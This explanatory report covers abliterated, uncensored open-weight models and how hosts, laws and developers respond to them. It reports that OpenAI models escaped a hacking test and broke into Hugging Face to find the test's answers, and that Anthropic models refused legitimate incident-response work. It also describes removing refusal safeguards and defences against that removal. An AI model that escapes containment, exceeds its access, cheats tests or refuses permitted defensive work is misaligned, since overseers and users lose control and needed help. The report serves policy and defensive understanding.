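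An abliterated copy can differ from the original in more than its weights. Huihui-ai's copy of Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions into the form a model expects, and the template garbled the system prompt. Fafuła noticed the problem, discarded the whole run and repeated it with the correct template, but an ordinary user would probably have blamed the model.

None of the four models beat buying and holding the shares. The abliterated copy of Gemma did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse when it fell, which is what extra optimism would produce. The trading was simulated, but a company that uses an abliterated model as an agent could see similar shifts in work unrelated to harmful requests.

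### Evidence of criminal use

Uncensored models run on private machines, so evidence of misuse comes from what people say and sell in public. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The researchers also found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and some of the role-play content they documented involved child sexual abuse.

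NPR reports that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI was advised to use Heretic. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. These cases show interest and some use, but not how much harm followed or whether the person could have managed without the model. NPR also notes that ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place have helped people plan mass violence.

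There is less public evidence about serious cyberattacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarizes an argument against banning open models by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert says that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. However, a month is a short time, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

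### Legitimate need and the Hugging Face intrusion

When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it could not tell whether the agent ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that neither guess was right and that the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a hacking test and were looking for the answers to it.

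The intrusion has become the best-known argument for models that refuse less. The company's staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions, including real attack code, to reconstruct what the agent had done between July 9 and 13. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

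GLM-5.2 was not abliterated. Hugging Face names Z.ai's own release, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* specifies a version that Nvidia had compressed to run on less hardware. Neither company had set out to remove refusals. The model could do the job because its original safeguards permit this kind of work. The incident is therefore strong evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control with looser rules on cybersecurity, but much weaker evidence that they need one with no refusals at all.

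Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails anyway. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Delangue's business depends on open models, but the point about permission is good. The main alternative is for a closed-model company to vet defenders and give them special access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Such a program helps organizations that joined before an attack, but not one that discovers during an attack that its AI tools refuse its requests.

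Other defensive uses require a model that will produce harmful material. Hunter suggests that police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks, and the security expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. According to 何, Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. No survey supports that claim, and 10a Labs' sorting of GitHub applications could not confirm or refute it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, because nobody controls a model once it is released.

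Arditi has called for research into ways people could adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all its safeguards. GLM-5.2 already behaves a little like this. CAISI found that it helps with exploit development but still blocks some sensitive questions about biology, though fewer than American models do. But attackers can get the same help, and CAISI warns that anyone who runs the model themselves can get around its remaining safeguards.

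## What model hosts and developers do about uncensored derivatives

Nobody can recall copies of an uncensored model that people have already downloaded, but a host can decide whether to keep offering it. Hugging Face makes many of these decisions and has handled them in very different ways since 2022.

### Three decisions at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate. He named it GPT-4chan, used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded after three days. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added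 warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it without technical skill. The staff later decided to block access completely.

Hugging Face had no content policy at the time to show users what to expect, but its terms of service allowed it to remove anything that caused it concern. One user objected that "a model is a tool". That was a weak defence of GPT-4chan, which produced abuse even when nobody asked for it. A student who gave it harmless tweets to continue got a racial slur on the first try. The objection is a better defence of an abliterated model, which mostly produces harmful text when a user requests it.

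When someone reported WizardLM-7B-Uncensored in May 2023, Hugging Face had a policy that set rules for comments and discussions but only invited public feedback on models. According to the company's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion that anyone can join, including the model's supporters.

The complaint, titled *Legal issue(s)*, concerned Meta's rights, not safety. Hartford had built the model on Meta's LLaMA and uploaded the complete weights. The complainant argued that this was illegal and that Hartford should have posted only "deltas", the differences from LLaMA's weights, which are useless without LLaMA. Hartford replied that Meta would send takedown notices if it objected, but agreed to switch to deltas "out of respect, not legal obligation". Another user pointed out that dozens of similar LLaMA derivatives had drawn no complaint, and suspected that the real objection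 was to the missing refusals. The thread hardly discussed whether a host should offer a model without refusals. A staff member closed it because of personal attacks, adding that the company was still investigating the report.

A month later Hugging Face extended its list of restricted content to models. The list includes anything that violates an applicable license. Gorwa and Veale report that in 2023 the company removed a model that apparently imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the license of one component banned political use. A developer could presumably use the same rule against abliteration by writing a license that forbids removing safeguards. Hugging Face would then be enforcing each developer's wishes, regardless of how dangerous the derivative was.

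In the third decision, in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted its conditions, and that other accounts were openly advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

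### What "designed to" leaves out

The October removal fits the wording of Hugging Face's policy. As recorded in May 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". An uploader who advertises a model for hacking states that it is designed for such use, while one who removes a model's refusals and describes it only as uncensored does not, although the two models may behave identically.

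The policy also restricts content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This clause could apply more broadly, but a language model does neither until someone prompts it, and many models with their safeguards intact will write malicious code if the request is worded well.

GitHub applies a similar test in more detail. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" using language models to create child sexual abuse material, terrorist content or nonconsensual sexual imagery. It judges each project in context, including its configuration, marketing, documentation, outside links and the help its maintainers give to users, which makes it harder to hide a harmful purpose behind a neutral title. The rule does not cover other harmful uses, such as hacking and fraud, or a general-purpose model whose maker promotes no particular use.

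Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host could judge: what the maker intended, how people have misused the model, and how they are likely to use it. Intention is by far the easiest to check, because moderators can often infer it from the model's title and description. Misuse mostly happens on private machines, where the host can't see it.

Judging models by their likely use would rule out most abliterated models, but also many others. Anthropic's researchers usually got past the safeguards of the original GLM-5.3, so a host that banned its derivatives for what they can do would need a reason to keep the original. GitHub has faced the same problem with ordinary software. It hosts Metasploit, a set of tools for breaking into computers, which security professionals use to test their own systems. In 2021, GitHub removed code that exploited known flaws in Microsoft's email software, and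 many in the security field protested because researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists.

Hugging Face could instead ban any model whose maker has deliberately removed safety training, whatever the stated purpose. That rule would be clearer than the present one, but it would also remove models that people use for fiction or security research. Moderators would still have to distinguish safety training from political censorship, or they might remove R1 1776 too. The current test avoids these problems, but in practice it mainly regulates how uploaders advertise models, because they can comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

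### What removal can achieve

Even when a developer withdraws its own model within hours, it may be too late to stop copies from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, from the same family as the model Hartford had altered, and withdrew it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

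Alan Woodward argues for stricter hosting even if it wouldn't make a model disappear. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from giving everyone the finished product. Woodward calls free distribution "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

The demand for uncensored models once uncensoring became easy, which surprised Nanda, supports this. Because a few accounts supply most downloads, closing them would also inconvenience a large share of users. It would not stop a skilled attacker, and 10a Labs' example of an account whose models remained available after it was gone suggests that copies would soon replace some of what was removed. Removal is mainly a way to slow casual access.

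Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic and describes safety training as "censorship", sees little to restrict. Abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine", he told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." His description of the edit is mostly right, but a model that no longer refuses requests is more dangerous the more information it can provide. Fafuła also found that abliterated models made more optimistic investment decisions, which is a reason to doubt that the edit only removes refusals.

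Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He has called for models that users could adapt without stripping their safeguards, but nobody has yet shown how to build one. Until someone does, hosts must either allow or refuse abliterated versions.

Hugging Face may soon make that choice under a new owner. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion, but the sale is not complete. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that it still needed regulators' approval. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking, on competition grounds, whether Nvidia would gain control of an important route by which AI models reach users. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but it could still moderate more or less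 strictly than Hugging Face does now.

### Selling access to an abliterated model

A host's policy does not affect a company that never uploads its weights. Since the end of August 2026, Abliteration AI has sold access to its version of GLM-5.3 without uploading the weights. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the company offers the model for offensive hacking, simulated attacks that test a client's defences, and testing AI agents. Its likely customers are developers who find the safeguards on models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too strict.

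The company has chosen to allow hacking, but the service still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. An abliterated model can't be relied on to refuse such requests, so the company probably blocks them with a separate filter. A hosted model is easier to control than a downloaded one, because the company can change the filter at any time and close a customer's account.

Critics focused on the business itself. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market for companies that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, was alarmed that an American company could commercialize dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

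Tech Against Terrorism has proposed addressing such services by applying safety obligations throughout a model's supply chain, including to its developer, the sites that host it and the companies that run it for customers. It argues that the companies running models are especially well placed to check on customers who use stripped models at scale. This is more practical than policing downloads, because these companies have a record of who is paying and can monitor how they use the model. Abliteration AI's own filter shows that some control is possible. The proposal would not affect people who run a model on their own hardware, and a provider could move to a country without such rules.

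### Legal duties

American law does not currently impose these obligations. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for checking major developers' new models before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it excludes open-source models. No federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards, so removing them does not violate any such policy.

The European Union regulates general-purpose models directly, and someone who modifies one can take on a developer's legal duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses far less, and even the $1,200 spent removing GLM-5.3's safeguards is trivial beside the cost of training a large model. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much new ability a modification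 might add, but a poor one of how much safety it removes.

Model hosts have few legal duties designed for them. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the text of the EU's AI Act was settled, expected the Act to treat sites like Hugging Face as neither developers nor users of the models they host. They expected that regulators could still order takedowns under product-safety law. The strictest parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer.

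Smaller platforms must still enforce their own terms proportionately. Removing one hacking model while leaving similar ones up without explanation may be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Some laws against extreme content could reach further because they cover tools as well as finished material. Gorwa and Veale think that a model able to restate the contents of a terrorist training manual would probably fall under the UK's ban on spreading information useful to terrorists. The ban would then also apply to many ordinary models, which would make it a very blunt way to regulate abliterated ones.

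### Making refusal harder to remove

Few rules apply to the people who modify models or the platforms that host them, so much depends on what developers do before they publish. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer model was harder to abliterate in some pairs but not in others.

Researchers have tried to make models more resistant to abliteration, for example by training them on refusals that spread the refusal signal over many tokens of the reply. In results that Young reviews, abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in models without this training.

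Developers can also remove the refusal direction at random moments during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, so that it learns to refuse by other means. This method cut the success of attacks by about 95%. A related form of training reduced the success rate of one attack on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%.

A third approach is to train the model so that, once attackers remove its refusals, most of its answers to dangerous requests are false. An attacker might see a compliance rate near 100% but get little usable help. A security researcher who abliterated the model for honest reasons could also be misled, and would have no easy way to tell which answers to trust.

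These results are encouraging, but many of the defences target one way of finding the refusal direction, and Young warns that they may lose their value against edits that don't rely on it. Some developers have trained models to withstand harmful fine-tuning rather than abliteration, and a determined abliteration attack still succeeded against such models between 79% and 98% of the time, compared with 99% for an undefended one. Several of the tests also used models of about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than GLM-5.3. None of these methods can protect a model whose weights are already public.

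### Removing the knowledge instead

Developers can also try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, since abliteration cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Hacking would be hard to filter out, because it draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which developers want to improve. Filtering may work better for knowledge that overlaps little with ordinary work, such as the details of a particular weapon. But it withholds that knowledge from defenders as well as attackers, and someone with the weights can try to restore it by fine-tuning the model on the missing material. That takes more effort and expertise than abliteration, since the attacker has to find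 the material first.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try to strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model before releasing it, and to publish the results. It knows of no major release for which a developer has done this. If the developer could remove the safeguards and the model was highly capable, the developer might restrict or cancel the release. The organization supports open models in general and presents the test as a way to make them safer.

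The test would cost little compared with training a model, and it would give hosts and governments better evidence than a developer's assurances. But for many current models, the result is easy to predict. It is harder to decide how capable a model with removable safeguards can be before its developer should keep the weights private, and the proposal does not set that limit.
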